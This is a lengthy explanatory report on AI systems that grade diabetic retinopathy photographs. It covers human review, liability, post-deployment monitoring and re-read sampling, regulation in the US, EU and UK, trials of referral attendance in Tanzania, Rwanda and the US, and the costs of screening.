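Both software and human graders miss disease. In London, the best products were at least as sensitive as the primary graders. In the Thai programme, software found far more disease than routine graders did, so letting graders overrule it could easily have lowered detection. The case for human reading is stronger in a service with well-trained graders and regular checks, such as England's, and weaker where graders are overworked or unavailable.

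Much of what people call clinician review does not cover the cases the software has cleared, so it cannot catch the ones the software missed. In Scotland, human graders check the cases iGradingM flags, which protects ophthalmology clinics from false alarms but does very little for a person the software wrongly clears. That person goes home on the software's result alone, as an American patient does after a negative result from IDx-DR. Scotland has a wider safety margin because its software flags any retinopathy, while the American systems do not flag the mildest disease. But anyone who considers the Scottish pathway safe has accepted autonomous negative results. The remaining dispute is mainly about how cautious the threshold should be and whether people should review positive results.

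Where specialist appointments are scarce, there is a strong case for having human graders check the photographs that the software flags. EyeArt flagged nearly 98,000 of the London visits, but only about 24,000 of those had referable disease. Without human graders, the other 74,000 would also have led to appointments, though some of them had ungradable photographs and did need follow-up. Raising the software's threshold would reduce that number but miss more disease. Human graders can remove false alarms instead, and the Scottish test suggests that they wrongly dismiss few real cases.

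Human readers also take minutes to process images that software processes in seconds, according to Digital Health's *The case for scaling AI in screening for disease*, by the leader of the London evaluation. The more important delay is the time photographs wait for a reader. At Stanford's clinics in California, results from human readers took up to a week. The UK National Screening Committee reports that patients referred by the software alone were about three times as likely to attend the university eye clinic within 90 days as those who had waited for a person, though the study did not adjust for differences between the patients. LSHTM's *AI screening helps more people with diabetes access sight-saving eye care* (2026) also reports that attendance at specialist appointments almost doubled with AI-supported screening.

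If delay keeps patients away, having a human check every positive result could make some of them miss treatment. This is a serious objection in a clinic that may not see the patient again, but less so in England, where screening services have to check that people referred for retinopathy reach the hospital. According to the British review, an English patient with a positive result would still have to wait for a secondary grader, so the Stanford benefit would not carry over. Software could speed up negative results there, but speed matters least for those.

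The access argument for using AI without human review is strongest where no one is available to read the photographs. If a rural clinic has no grader, requiring human review may mean not offering the test at all, and a fair comparison would then include the undetected disease in people who go unscreened. English services already have graders, so a shortage there is more likely to delay results than to prevent people from having photographs taken.

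Supporters of autonomy also point out that software is more consistent than people, because the same version normally gives the same photograph the same grade. The Navarre GPs show how much individual readers can vary. But software also repeats its mistakes. If it misses a faint pattern of new vessels once, it will probably miss the same pattern in every clinic that uses it, and running it again won't help. Human graders make different mistakes, so a second person can find what the first missed. A person can also notice a suspicious optic disc or a naevus that the software has no category for. The software's grades may also change over time, since manufacturers regularly update their products.

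Hanhart and colleagues worry that trainee doctors who rely on the software's grades will never learn to recognise an implausible one. Screening services could have a similar problem if software replaced primary graders, because future secondary graders gain much of their experience from first readings. A service that still expected experienced people to check the software would need another way to train them.

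### Who answers for a missed case?

If a primary care clinic tells a woman that her result is negative and she later loses sight from new vessels that were visible in the photographs, the doctor who passed on the result may never have seen the photographs and probably couldn't have graded them. No ophthalmologist was involved either. Hanhart and colleagues describe responsibility in such cases as unresolved.

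IDx-DR's manufacturer accepts contractual liability for diagnostic errors, whereas most companies selling medical AI disclaim liability and leave it with physicians. Critics call those physicians "liability sinks" because they take the blame for decisions they have little control over. The manufacturer's promise is better for the clinic and gives the company a financial reason to find its own errors. However, its contract with a clinic does not by itself determine whom an injured patient can sue.

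Requiring a doctor to sign every result would give the patient a named person to hold responsible, but it would make the result safer only if the doctor had the photographs, the training and enough time to disagree. Otherwise it would create the liability sink that critics object to, in which the doctor is blamed for errors they had no real chance to catch.

Scotland makes an institution accountable instead. Under Healthcare Improvement Scotland's 2026 standards for diabetic eye screening, the national programme board is accountable for the screening pathway, including assessment, diagnosis and referral. Each regional health board must also provide competent graders and take part in external quality checks. This arrangement suits triage, because no individual has read the photographs that the software clears, but accountability for a programme is not the same as legal liability to a patient.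 The wider British rules are also changing, and in October 2026 the government accepted all 44 recommendations of a doctor-led commission on regulating AI in healthcare, according to Healthcare Today's *Government accepts doctor-led AI use in healthcare recommendations in full* (2026).

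## How is a system checked once it is in use?

Health services can check a grading system by having people re-read some of the photographs it has cleared, by monitoring how often it flags patients or rejects their photographs, and by tracing patients whose disease is found later. Re-reading is the most direct way to find missed cases, but a 10% sample, the share England uses for its human graders, is small for this purpose. If the best London product had cleared patients there for two years, it would have missed about ten cases of proliferative retinopathy, and a 10% sample would have had a 35% chance of including none of them.

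### Why accuracy can change

A system can become less accurate even if its code stays the same, because its accuracy also depends on the photographs and the patients. Macdonald and colleagues list the camera, the photographic protocol, any processing before the analysis and the file format among the things that can affect accuracy. These can vary widely within a single service. In north-east London, Fajtl and colleagues found photographs ranging from 150 by 300 pixels to 6,000 by 4,000.

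According to *Distributional Shifts in Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Screening*, accuracy falls as photographs become less like the ones in the training set. A standard network will also label a picture as referable with high confidence even when it doesn't show a retina. A camera fault could therefore first appear as a rise in referrals, which a busy clinic might mistake for a rise in disease.

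The mix of patients also changes. In October 2023, England began inviting people for screening every two years instead of every year once they had two clear results in a row. People without retinopathy should therefore make up a smaller share of each year's visits, so any product will flag a larger share of visits. If half of the clear visits in the London data had come from people who qualified for the longer interval, the new schedule would have raised EyeArt's screen-positive rate from 48.5% to about 53%, with no change in the software's accuracy. An ageing population would be more worrying, because several products detect less of the disease in older people.

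Finally, most products receive regular updates, which may alter the algorithm itself, according to the UK National Screening Committee's 2026 review. Independent evidence usually covers an older version. The British cost studies that included EyeArt used version 1, the committee's 2021 review assessed version 2.1, and the London study tested version 3.0.0. The London study invited its first manufacturers in May 2022 and published its accuracy results in 2025, a long gap for software that is updated regularly.

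### Did the photographs change, or the software?

When a screening system's results change after a software update, the cause may be the update or a change in the photographs or patients. To check the effect of the update, a service can keep a fixed set of old photographs and run both the old and new versions of the software on it. Any difference in results comes from the update. The service can also run the old version on recent photographs. If that version flags a different share of visits than it used to, the photographs or the patients have changed.

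The London collection would suit the first test well because it contains 1,978 visits with proliferative disease. If an update lowered a product's sensitivity for these from 99.5% to 95.8%, the number missed would rise from about 10 to 83, too large a rise to be due to chance. The test need not take long, because Fajtl and colleagues cut the slowest product's running time from 105 days to 15 by processing batches of photographs in parallel. They also designed their platform for repeated use. But the collection stays useful only as long as manufacturers can't train their software on it.

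The second test depends on the manufacturer keeping the old version available. A clinic that sends its photographs to a company's server, as users of the four American products do, may be unable to run last year's software. It should at least get the manufacturer to announce each update and record the version number with every result. Otherwise, nobody could later tell which version cleared a particular patient.

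Macdonald and colleagues suggest silent trials to check how well software works with new patients or in a new clinic, which tests on stored photographs can't show. In a silent trial, the software reads current photographs alongside the human graders, but nobody acts on its results. The trial can also reveal whether accuracy drops when the software moves from a research server to a clinic's everyday computer system. It would be sensible to run one before any major update, although this only works where people still grade the same photographs.

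Some changes can be found without human grades. *Deep Hypothesis Tests Detect Clinically Relevant Subgroup Shifts in Medical Images* (2023) proposes statistical tests that look for changes in the mix of images a system receives. The paper argues for such monitoring after release because camera settings and patient characteristics both affect how a retina looks in a photograph. If more patients come from a group on which the software performs poorly, it can harm more people even if its accuracy for each group stays the same. An alarm from such a test is a reason to investigate but does not prove a fault, because a new camera may change the colours of every photograph without affecting accuracy.

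### Rates to watch at each clinic

The screen-positive rate and the ungradable rate are the easiest figures to monitor, because the software produces them as it works. They are most useful when a service breaks them down by clinic, camera and software version.

| What the service sees | A likely cause | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| One clinic's ungradable rate rises | Camera, lighting or a new operator | The rejected photographs |
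| One camera's screen-positive rate rises | Dust or a changed setting | Marks that recur in the same place |
| Every clinic's screen-positive rate changes on the same day | A software update | Both versions on stored photographs |
| The screen-positive rate drifts over months | A change in who attends | Rates by age and previous grade |
| The ungradable rate falls but the photographs look no better | A more lenient quality check | Cleared sets that people call ungradable |

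The last row matters because a falling ungradable rate can mean that the software is accepting unreadable photographs, even though it looks like an improvement. In the Danish trial of RetinaLyze, the software rejected none of the photographs, although specialists considered nearly a fifth unreadable.

A service also has to define these rates the same way each time. *The Clinical Influence after Implementation of Convolutional Neural Network-Based Software* reports the share of patients with usable photographs of both eyes before and after a clinic introduced the VeriSee system. The share rose from 65.4% (468 of 716) in June 2019 to 71.9% (503 of 700) in October. Chance would not easily explain that rise, but the paper describes different rules for the two months. In June, a photograph counted as usable only if it passed checks by the software, ophthalmologists and endocrinologists, while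 in October the ophthalmologists' check was not required. Dropping that check could have produced the whole improvement. By the endocrinologists' judgement alone, the share of usable images rose from 73% to 78%, which was not statistically significant.

Neither rate measures sensitivity. If a product started missing new vessels in a few dozen people a year, its screen-positive rate would barely change, because that rate covers tens of thousands of visits. To find those people, someone has to look at photographs that the software has cleared.

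### What a 10% re-read can detect

Rudnicka and colleagues recorded 1,978 visits with proliferative disease over two years. At 99.5% sensitivity, NEC missed about 10 of them. A random 10% sample would contain one of these missed cases on average, but the chance that it would contain none is 35% (0.9^10).

| Product | Sensitivity for proliferative disease | Cases missed in two years | Cleared sets to re-read (10%) | Missed cases expected in the sample | Chance that it contains none |
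|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEC | 99.5% | 10 | 5,300 | 1 | 35% |
| EyeArt | 99.4% | 12 | 10,400 | 1.2 | 28% |
| EyeCheckup AI | 97.5% | 49 | 7,100 | 4.9 | Under 1% |
| OphtAI | 95.8% | 83 | 13,300 | 8.3 | Under 0.1% |

(These are estimates from the published percentages. They assume that the re-reader recognises every missed case, which is optimistic, since the software may miss the faintest ones.)

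Two years of re-reading would distinguish OphtAI from NEC fairly reliably, but it could not detect a slight decline in NEC's performance. If an update doubled NEC's misses to 20, the re-read sample would contain two of them on average and would still have a 12% chance of containing none.

Finding no missed cases in the sample does provide some reassurance. If the software had missed 28 cases, the sample would have only about a 5% chance of including none of them. A service that finds none in two years can therefore be fairly confident that sensitivity is above roughly 98.6%, which is about how often London's primary graders recorded any retinopathy in these cases. After three months, with about 250 proliferative cases, the same result would rule out only a sensitivity below about 89%, so a short pilot that finds no missed cases is very weak evidence that the software is safe.

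Re-reading 30% of the negatives instead of 10% lowers the chance of finding none of NEC's ten misses from 35% to 3%, but people would have to re-read 16,000 sets instead of 5,300. EyeArt clears many more patients, so a 30% sample would be about 31,000 sets.

Combining results from many services would reveal a drop in sensitivity sooner. England carried out over 2.2 million screening appointments in 2017/18, according to Rudnicka and colleagues, about 20 times north-east London's yearly number. If the rest of the country resembled north-east London, England would also have about 20 times as many cases. If an update then cut sensitivity from 99.5% to 95.8% everywhere, the number of missed proliferative cases in a national 10% sample would rise from a little under one a month to about seven. A single service the size of north-east London, also sampling 10%, would need about 20 months to collect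 that many. But national totals can hide a fault at one clinic, so local checks would still be needed.

Services can also count all missed referable disease, which is much more common. NEC missed about 320 referable cases, so a 10% sample should contain about 32, and a doubling to 64 would be obvious. But most of the missed cases are background retinopathy with maculopathy. If NEC's sensitivity fell to OphtAI's level for proliferative disease only, the total in the sample would rise from 32 to about 39, which could easily be chance. Reporting proliferative cases separately would make this drop in sensitivity much easier to see.

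Results for ethnic groups are even harder to monitor this way. Fajtl and colleagues expected about 300 proliferative cases among Black patients in the two years. At 99.5% sensitivity, the software would miss one or two, and a 10% sample would probably include none of them. A single service can compare screen-positive and ungradable rates by age, sex and ethnicity within months, but it needs pooled data or a large stored collection to compare how often the software misses serious disease.

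### Disagreements and later harm

Disagreements between the software and human graders can show what kinds of mistakes the software makes. In a triage service, most will be about false alarms, because people mainly see the image sets that the software has flagged. Reviewing these cases can reveal dust, reflections or a badly chosen threshold. Missed disease can be found only by re-reading image sets that the software marked negative, so a service should analyse the two groups separately. A low overall rate of disagreement might mean only that graders accept whatever the software flags.

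It also helps to compare grades, not just referrals. In the VeriSee clinic, the software graded more images as referable than the ophthalmologists did (175 of 981, compared with 91), but fewer as proliferative (26, compared with 40). A service that used the software's grade to decide who gets an urgent appointment could leave some of the most serious cases waiting, even if it referred them all.

Tracing patients who are later found to have serious disease covers everyone the software has cleared, not just a tenth of them. When a screening visit finds proliferative disease, or an eye hospital records serious sight loss from retinopathy, the service can retrieve the patient's earlier photographs and have an expert read them without seeing the old result. If the expert finds new vessels in those photographs, the software missed them. If the retina was clear, the disease probably developed between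 visits, and no reader could have found it.

This check is slow, since cleared patients in England don't return for a year or two, and some don't return at all. According to the UK National Screening Committee's review, only 67.9% of the people invited in 2020/21, during the pandemic, attended. Hospital records could identify some of the others. An American clinic that uses software autonomously would find it harder to trace patients, because many have no regular eye doctor and may change insurer or clinic. Such a clinic also has the greatest need to trace them, because it may have nobody on staff who can re-read the images the software cleared. It could pay an outside reading centre to grade a sample of those images.

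### What the British evaluation would check

The UK National Screening Committee's review proposes an in-service evaluation, much of which is monitoring. Services would report accuracy by screening centre, age, sex and ethnicity, record how often the test fails, and use disputed cases to study the software's errors. They would also assess the grading pathway as a whole.

The review suggests raising the share of the system's negative results that people re-read, temporarily or permanently. Macdonald and colleagues compare this to the extra checks on human graders who are in training or have fallen below the required standard. The comparison is good, but a faulty update affects every clinic that installs it rather than one trainee's queue of photographs.

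The review doesn't set a size for the larger sample. Based on the London figures, the size should probably depend on how many proliferative cases the evaluation will include. A study in one service might require re-reading half of the negatives, while a study across ten services could provide as much information about a shared fault from far fewer in each. The safest approach would be to re-read all negatives for a short period, which would also show whether the new installation works, and then reduce the share in stages. The share could be raised again temporarily after each major update.

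The review also recommends that the programme consider doing its own monitoring, beyond what manufacturers must do by law, to assess changes that come with updates. This seems necessary because a manufacturer sees the software's results but may never learn what a hospital found when it examined the patient.

Once software has replaced primary graders, newer software will be harder to evaluate. Macdonald and colleagues expect that new products may one day be compared with a combined pathway of software and people. If the existing software consistently misses some type of lesion, that pathway's final grades will contain the same error. Services would need to keep some fully human grading, if only as an independent comparison.

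### What the law requires

Under the FDA's reporting rules, a manufacturer generally has 30 days to report that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, or malfunctioned in a way that could do so if it happened again. Hospitals and outpatient diagnostic centres also have reporting duties, but doctors' offices do not, which leaves a gap for software designed for use in primary care. Reporting harm from a missed case also depends on someone connecting a patient's sight loss with a negative result from a year or more earlier.

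Since December 2022, US law has also allowed the FDA to authorise some future updates in advance. The manufacturer submits a "predetermined change control plan", which describes the intended changes, how the company will test them and what results it will accept. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the company can release updates that fit it without another application. Patients can benefit from improvements sooner, but the company's own testing becomes more important.

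In the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to collect evidence on a device throughout its life. They must report serious incidents within 15 days, or sooner in the most severe cases. Rudnicka and colleagues looked for Class IIa devices when they invited companies. Manufacturers of devices in this class must update a safety report at least every two years. They give it to the notified body but don't have to publish it, so a hospital choosing a product may never see it.

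The EU's AI Act will add duties on record-keeping, human oversight and monitoring for medical AI that needs a notified body's approval. These duties do not yet apply to retinopathy software. The Act as passed in 2024 would apply them from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to August 2028.

In June 2025, Great Britain introduced stricter rules on monitoring devices after sale, including a 15-day limit for reporting most serious incidents. A voluntary British standard, BS 30440, covers the validation of AI used in healthcare, and Rudnicka and colleagues state that their method complies with it. That supports the quality of their test, but a test on stored photographs can't show that anyone is monitoring the software in a clinic.

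None of these laws specifies how many negative results a screening service should re-read. They rely heavily on incident reports, but a missed case of retinopathy may look like ordinary disease progression unless someone re-examines the earlier photographs.

### What live programmes have published

The most encouraging result comes from Google's system. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* compared the system's output in a clinical setting with grades that ophthalmologists had agreed on. Sensitivity was 97.0% and specificity 96.4% for severe pre-proliferative or proliferative disease, and 95.9% and 94.9% for all sight-threatening disease. The paper describes performance as similar to that in earlier studies of the system, so there was no sign of a large decline. But a single study of this kind can't show whether accuracy changed between updates.

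In Thailand, clinic staff could see immediately that Google's software was rejecting too many photographs. But when software wrongly clears a patient, the patient leaves with a normal result and nobody at the clinic has reason to suspect a mistake. Scotland has the longest experience with these systems, and its published checks on iGradingM have found missed disease, including referable maculopathy.

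There is little published evidence on what happens to such patients. None of the before-and-after studies in the UK National Screening Committee's review measured whether the number of people losing their sight changed. The reviewers also found no study that replaced the primary grader with software, kept the later human stages, and compared the final grades with those of a fully human pathway.

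## Does AI screening bring more people to treatment, and at what cost?

In several trials, AI screening has brought more people with retinopathy to an eye specialist. In the largest, in Tanzania, 35.9% of people with referable disease reached a specialist within eight weeks of AI-supported screening, compared with 18.2% after the usual screening. Much of the gain probably came from telling people their result before they went home, which the software made possible. There is still no evidence on whether AI screening reduces sight loss. The best-known estimate of savings in England is based on old software.

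### Where people drop out

Screening protects someone's sight only if they complete five steps: having the photographs taken, receiving a result, getting a referral if they need one, attending the eye clinic and having the treatment. If 80% of those who reach each step complete it, only 33% of people complete all five.

AI can affect the first four steps. A clinic with no grader can offer the test, the patient can have a result within minutes, the software determines who needs a referral, and a prompt result may make people more likely to attend the referral appointment. AI affects treatment indirectly, by changing how much time ophthalmologists have for it. They could have more time if they no longer have to read photographs, or less if the software refers people who don't need to see them.

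In the Kilimanjaro region of Tanzania, many patients were lost at the fourth step. From 2010 to 2020, a mobile team photographed patients at diabetes clinics, and a trainee ophthalmologist at the referral hospital graded the pictures, usually a few weeks later. Only 42% of the people referred went to the hospital, according to *Artificial intelligence-supported diabetic retinopathy screening in Tanzania* (Cleland, Bascaran and colleagues, 2024). Some patients had no telephone, and the country has no widely available postal service. In 300 interviews, people who understood that retinopathy was treatable and knew where the hospital was were more likely to go.

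### The Tanzanian trial

The trial tested whether an immediate result would help. LSHTM announced the findings on 13 October 2026, and *The Lancet Global Health* published them. The researchers randomly assigned 2,378 people at 24 hospitals to AI or standard grading. In the AI group, SELENA+ graded the photographs on the spot, and a member of the screening team explained the result in person. In the standard group, trainee ophthalmologists graded the photographs, and patients received the result by telephone, typically after two to four weeks. The protocol specified the same counselling script for both groups.

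*Artificial Intelligence for DR detection in LMICs* (low- and middle-income countries), from the International Centre for Eye Health, reports that people who attended the clinic took an average of 10.9 days to do so in the AI group and 36.9 days in the standard group. Attendance was 17.7 percentage points higher in the AI group, or one extra person at the clinic for every five or six with referable disease. When planning the trial, the researchers assumed that 22.5% of the people screened would have referable disease. At that rate, of the 225 affected people in every 1,000 screened, about 81 would reach the clinic in time with AI and 144 would not, compared with 41 who would reach it in time without AI.

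The result depends on both detection and attendance. Graders from the English programme decided who truly had referable disease, and the percentages include all of these people, even those whom SELENA+ or the trainees may have missed. If the trainees missed more disease than the software did, some of the improvement came from better grading.

The eight-week limit may also favour the AI group. A person who got their result after four weeks had only four weeks left to attend. The average waits before attending differed by 26 days, which is about as long as the standard group waited for a result, so people in both groups may have acted about equally fast once they had their results. Some in the standard group may have attended after the eight weeks. Cleland and colleagues chose the limit because a shorter one would have favoured AI even more, and because later visits are harder to attribute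 to screening.

The trial also had a safeguard that an ordinary service might lack. Trainees graded the AI group's photographs too. If they saw referable disease in a patient SELENA+ had cleared, a senior grader reviewed the case and the team could call the patient back.

### The software or the immediate result?

The Tanzanian groups differed in who graded the photographs, when patients heard the result, and whether they heard it in person. The International Centre for Eye Health suggests that receiving the result immediately and discussing it in person explain part of the difference in outcomes.

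In an earlier trial in Rwanda, software screened 827 people and identified 275 for referral, according to *Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management of Diabetic Retinopathy*. The researchers randomly assigned the 275 to hear immediately or three to five days later, after a human had graded the photographs. In the immediate group, 51.5% attended their referral, compared with 39.6% in the delayed group. Better detection can't explain the difference, because the same software had selected everyone.

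The Rwandan result is fairly weak evidence, though. The odds ratio was 1.62, with a confidence interval from 1.00 (no effect) to 2.61. The immediate group also received a colour-coded report at the clinic, while the others got a text message and a phone call, so the trial didn't fully separate the effect of when people got their results from the effect of how they got them.

Evidence from Stanford's clinics, where attendance roughly tripled after IDx-DR was introduced, also suggests that immediate results may increase attendance. Patients whose photographs the software couldn't grade still had to wait for a human reader, and the UK National Screening Committee reports that 12 of 103 (11.7%) attended the university eye clinic within 90 days. The rate was 12.0% before the software was introduced, when people read all the photographs, and 35.5% among patients who got an immediate positive result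 from the software. The patients with ungradable photographs may have differed in other ways. Another 33.7% of the immediate-result group went to eye doctors elsewhere, but there is no matching figure for the earlier patients, so the true gap between those two groups could be larger or smaller.

A better test would have a human grader read the photographs remotely while the patient waits, followed by the same conversation. If attendance matched the AI group's, the benefit would come from speed. But *Implementing an artificial intelligence system into a diabetic eye screening programme* (Cleland, Makupa and colleagues, 2024) reports that Tanzania has only 0.8 ophthalmologists per million people, against a global average of 31.7, so software may be the only practical way to give patients immediate results there. A service that buys the software but still sends results weeks later should expect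 much less benefit.

### Why the earlier studies look so different

*Referral uptake after diabetic retinopathy screening with artificial intelligence-assisted care pathways* (Leigh, Sherrington and colleagues, 2026) combined the results of six earlier studies. On average, people were 1.89 times as likely to take up a referral after AI-assisted screening (confidence interval 1.18 to 3.03). Results varied very widely between the studies, partly because they compared AI with different things.

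| Study | Compared with | Attended after AI | Attended in comparison group | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanzania, randomised | Human grading, result by phone after weeks | 35.9% | 18.2% | 8 weeks |
| Rwanda, randomised | Same AI referral, result after 3–5 days | 51.5% | 39.6% | 12 months |
| US, young people, randomised | Referring everyone untested | 64% | 22% | 6 months |
| US, primary care | Referring everyone untested, earlier patients | 55.4% | 18.7% | 12 months |
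| US, Stanford | Human grading, earlier patients | 35.5% | 12.0% | 90 days |
| China | Human grading in the previous six weeks | 77.8% | 58.4% | 2 weeks |
| Thailand | Human grading in alternate weeks | 89.1% | 70.9% or 77.3% | Not stated |

(The review gives two figures for the Thai comparison group. The Tanzanian trial is too recent to be in it.)

Several of these studies made other changes alongside AI grading. The Thai patients in the AI group got automatic text reminders, staff at the American primary care clinic phoned people to book appointments, and the Chinese patients received computer-generated advice about their diabetes. Leigh and colleagues judged that four of the six studies were non-randomised comparisons that hadn't properly controlled for such differences.

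They also write that AI leads to one additional completed referral for about every four patients screened, but it should be every four patients *referred*. In Rwanda, where a third of those screened needed a referral, the same effect would mean one additional completed referral for about every 12 people screened.

*Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (Wolf, Channa and colleagues, 2024) reports an American trial that randomly assigned 164 people aged 8 to 21 at a diabetes centre to an IDx-DR test during their visit or a referral to an eye specialist. All 81 people in the AI group completed an eye examination, compared with 18 of 82 in the referral group. This is a real benefit, but the AI group was tested while already at the clinic, and the referral group had to make another trip. Taking photographs at the clinic and having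 a person read them remotely might have raised the number of completed examinations nearly as much.

The two follow-up rates come from different kinds of patients. Of the 25 people the software flagged, 16 saw a specialist (64%). In the other group, 18 people did, which was 22% of everyone referred for a routine examination, none of whom turned out to have retinopathy. People who had just heard they had an eye disease were, unsurprisingly, more willing to go.

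Most of the 25 were probably false alarms. Measured against a retina specialist's review of the photographs, the software had a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 78.9%, which is consistent with about ten of the 25 having disease and 15 not having it. The trial used the software outside its approved age range, and one of the researchers was affiliated with the company that makes it.

### Getting more people photographed

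After introducing AI, American clinics also recorded more people completing their annual eye screening. At Stanford's clinics, the share who completed it rose from 67.2% in March 2021 to 78.1% two years later. But the earlier period included the first year of the pandemic, and the clinics were working on other improvements at the same time, so the software may account for only part of the increase.

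The study at Johns Hopkins Medicine, in Maryland, is more convincing because it followed clinics with and without AI over the same years. Between 2019 and 2021, screening rose by 7.6 percentage points more at clinics that switched to AI than at those that didn't. Among Black patients, it rose by 12.2 points at the AI clinics and fell by 0.6 points at the others. The gap between Asian and Black patients at the AI clinics shrank from 15.6 points to 3.5, almost entirely because more Black patients were screened. But the clinics weren't chosen at random, and if those that switched had unusually low rates in 2019, their rates might have risen without AI.

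In rural Maine, one practice introduced EyeArt and another did not. About two and a half years later, the odds of screening were 2.82 times as high at the practice with EyeArt. The UK National Screening Committee's review overstates the difference by treating this odds ratio as a ratio of probabilities and saying patients were 2.8 times as likely to be screened. The practice with EyeArt had reached its target of screening 67% of patients. If its rate was 67%, the other practice's rate would be about 42%, making patients at the EyeArt practice roughly 1.6 times as likely to be screened. The study didn't adequately adjust for differences between the two practices.

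These gains would be hard to repeat in England, which already has an organised screening programme. The Spanish study of GPs in Navarre is closer to England's situation, but it did not measure how many of the patients who were called in for an eye examination attended, or how many needed treatment.

### What is known about sight loss

None of these before-and-after studies measured sight loss. The Tanzanian trial recorded treatment as a secondary outcome, but it was too small to show reliably whether more people received it, let alone whether they kept their sight.

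The case that AI screening saves sight is therefore indirect. Organised screening by people appears to work. By 2009/10, retinopathy was no longer the leading cause of certified blindness among working-age adults in England, for the first time in at least five decades, according to Retinal Physician. Better diabetes care probably also contributed. If AI brings more people with serious disease to a clinic that can treat them promptly, some should keep sight they would otherwise have lost. The number depends on how advanced their disease is and whether they return for further treatment, and attendance figures don't measure either.

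### What false alarms do to a clinic

False alarms matter most where specialists are scarce. The International Centre for Eye Health's *Comparing AI Models for Diabetic Retinopathy Detection* (2026) reports a test of four products on photographs of 689 people from the Kilimanjaro programme. Combining its results with the trial's planning assumption of 22.5% gives the expected number of referrals per 1,000 people screened.

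| Product | People with referable disease flagged (of 225) | People without it flagged (of 775) | Total referrals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remidio | 211 | 230 | 441 |
| SELENA+ | 207 | 210 | 417 |
| MONA | 201 | 180 | 381 |
| OphtAI | 189 | 163 | 352 |

With every product, about half of the people referred would not have referable disease. For SELENA+, that share would fall to about a fifth in a group like the one it was tested on, where 55% had referable disease.

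Tanzania has one ophthalmologist for every 1.25 million people. If a programme screened 20,000 people with diabetes a year in a population that size, probably about a quarter of everyone with diabetes there, SELENA+ would refer about 8,300 of them. If they all attended, the ophthalmologist would see 33 every working day, 17 of them without referable disease. At the attendance rate implied by the trial, about 39%, the ophthalmologist would see 13 a day, six or seven of them without referable disease. The ophthalmologist also has to treat cataracts, glaucoma and injuries.

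Accuracy figures from elsewhere could badly mislead anyone planning such a clinic. The trial team chose SELENA+ partly because a study in neighbouring Zambia had found a specificity of 89%. At that specificity, the software would raise about 85 false alarms per 1,000 people screened, compared with the 210 implied by the Tanzanian test.

If a person checked the flagged photographs, many of these referrals would be removed, but the delay might return. Suppose the check removed every false alarm, and attendance then fell to the level of the trial's standard group. For each 1,000 people screened, the clinic would see about 41 patients instead of 163, but only half as many people with disease. Clinics might do better to counsel and book patients immediately, then have a grader read the flagged photographs and cancel unnecessary appointments. They would still need a reliable way to reach people.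 A clinic could also refer only patients with more severe disease, as the Thai study did, and photograph milder cases again later.

Better attendance would help more than perfect software, because most of the people in the trial who didn't reach the clinic had probably already been told to go. If SELENA+ detected about 92% of referable disease in the trial, as it did in the four-product test, detecting all of it would have raised the share reaching a specialist from 35.9% to only about 39%.

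In the United States, software can reduce the number of specialist visits, because the usual advice is for everyone with diabetes to have a regular eye examination. The software referred 25 of 81 young people in Wolf and colleagues' trial, including 15 false alarms, which is far fewer appointments than sending all 81.

### Savings and costs

The most quoted British estimate, which draws on a 2016 study of 20,258 screening episodes, is that AI triage could save the NHS £8 million to £10 million a year. Retinal Physician repeated it in 2026. The article says England screens 2.2 million people each year, so the saving would be about £4 per person. A slightly higher licence fee, or more work for senior graders, could offset much of that.

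The older British economic studies tested early products. The UK National Screening Committee says they generally found software cheaper but less effective than manual grading. A single estimate would not fit every current product either, because the eight tested in London would have cut human grading by between 26% and 77%.

The committee's reviewers found only five newer economic studies, three from China, one from Brazil and one from the United States. Semi-automated grading would cut screening costs in Singapore by 20%, according to one model. Leigh and colleagues note that such models have had little real-world data on how many people attend screening and follow-up, and that attendance can matter more than the price of the software.

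The Tanzanian results show why. If either method cost a hypothetical $10 per person screened, usual screening would cost about $244 for each person with disease who reached the clinic in time, and AI screening would cost about $124. AI screening could therefore cost nearly twice as much per person screened before it became worse value on this measure. A full calculation would add the cost of false alarms and treatment, and estimate the benefit in quality-adjusted life years, which combine length and quality of life. The trial's protocol included such an analysis, and the International Centre for Eye Health's summary, *Study quantifies impact of diabetic retinopathy on quality of life in Tanzania*, describes estimates published in June 2026 that researchers could use for it.

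### Why uptake has been slow

American clinics have been able to bill for AI screening since 2021 under code 92229, which covers retinal imaging with automated analysis at the point of care, but that does not guarantee they will use it often. Bonavitacola (2026), in *AAO 2026*, reports that Mass General Brigham, a large hospital system in Massachusetts, used grant money to install AI cameras in 20 clinics over three years. The clinics have carried out just over 4,000 examinations, or about 200 each, although every clinic had at least 500 patients with diabetes. If the average camera was in place for half of the three years, each clinic averaged only two or three examinations a week.

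At that rate, the fixed costs per test are high. A $10,000 camera, for example, would add $50 to each of the first 200 tests, before staff time and software fees. The software produced a result in only 72% of the Massachusetts examinations. With 18% positive, between 41% and 46% of patients would still need to see a specialist if the clinics referred everyone without a result.

Besides installing the camera, the team had to connect it to the hospital's computer systems, find local partners and make sure that specialists would accept referred patients. American quality measures reward clinics for completed eye examinations, according to Wolf and colleagues. This gives clinics more reason to take the photographs than to follow up with patients who never see a specialist.

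The programme in Tanzania faced different obstacles. Rural hospitals had poor internet connections, and privacy law prevented the programme from sending photographs abroad without a formal agreement, which ruled out most cloud-based products. Some companies would not install their software on a local laptop in case someone stole the code. The product also had to work with the programme's existing camera. Cleland and colleagues needed only two to three hours to install the chosen product, SELENA+, and less than an hour to train the photographer, who also had to start explaining results to patients and answering their questions.

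National programmes can move faster when they organise cameras and referrals together. Oman's programme had screened more than 43,000 people with diabetes by August 2026, according to Times of Oman's *National AI project screens over 43,000 diabetic patients to prevent vision loss* (2026). Tanzania's health ministry has committed to using AI in screening programmes in several regions. It will also need more treatment capacity, because new regions may lack the laser and injection treatments already available at the hospital that received the trial's patients.
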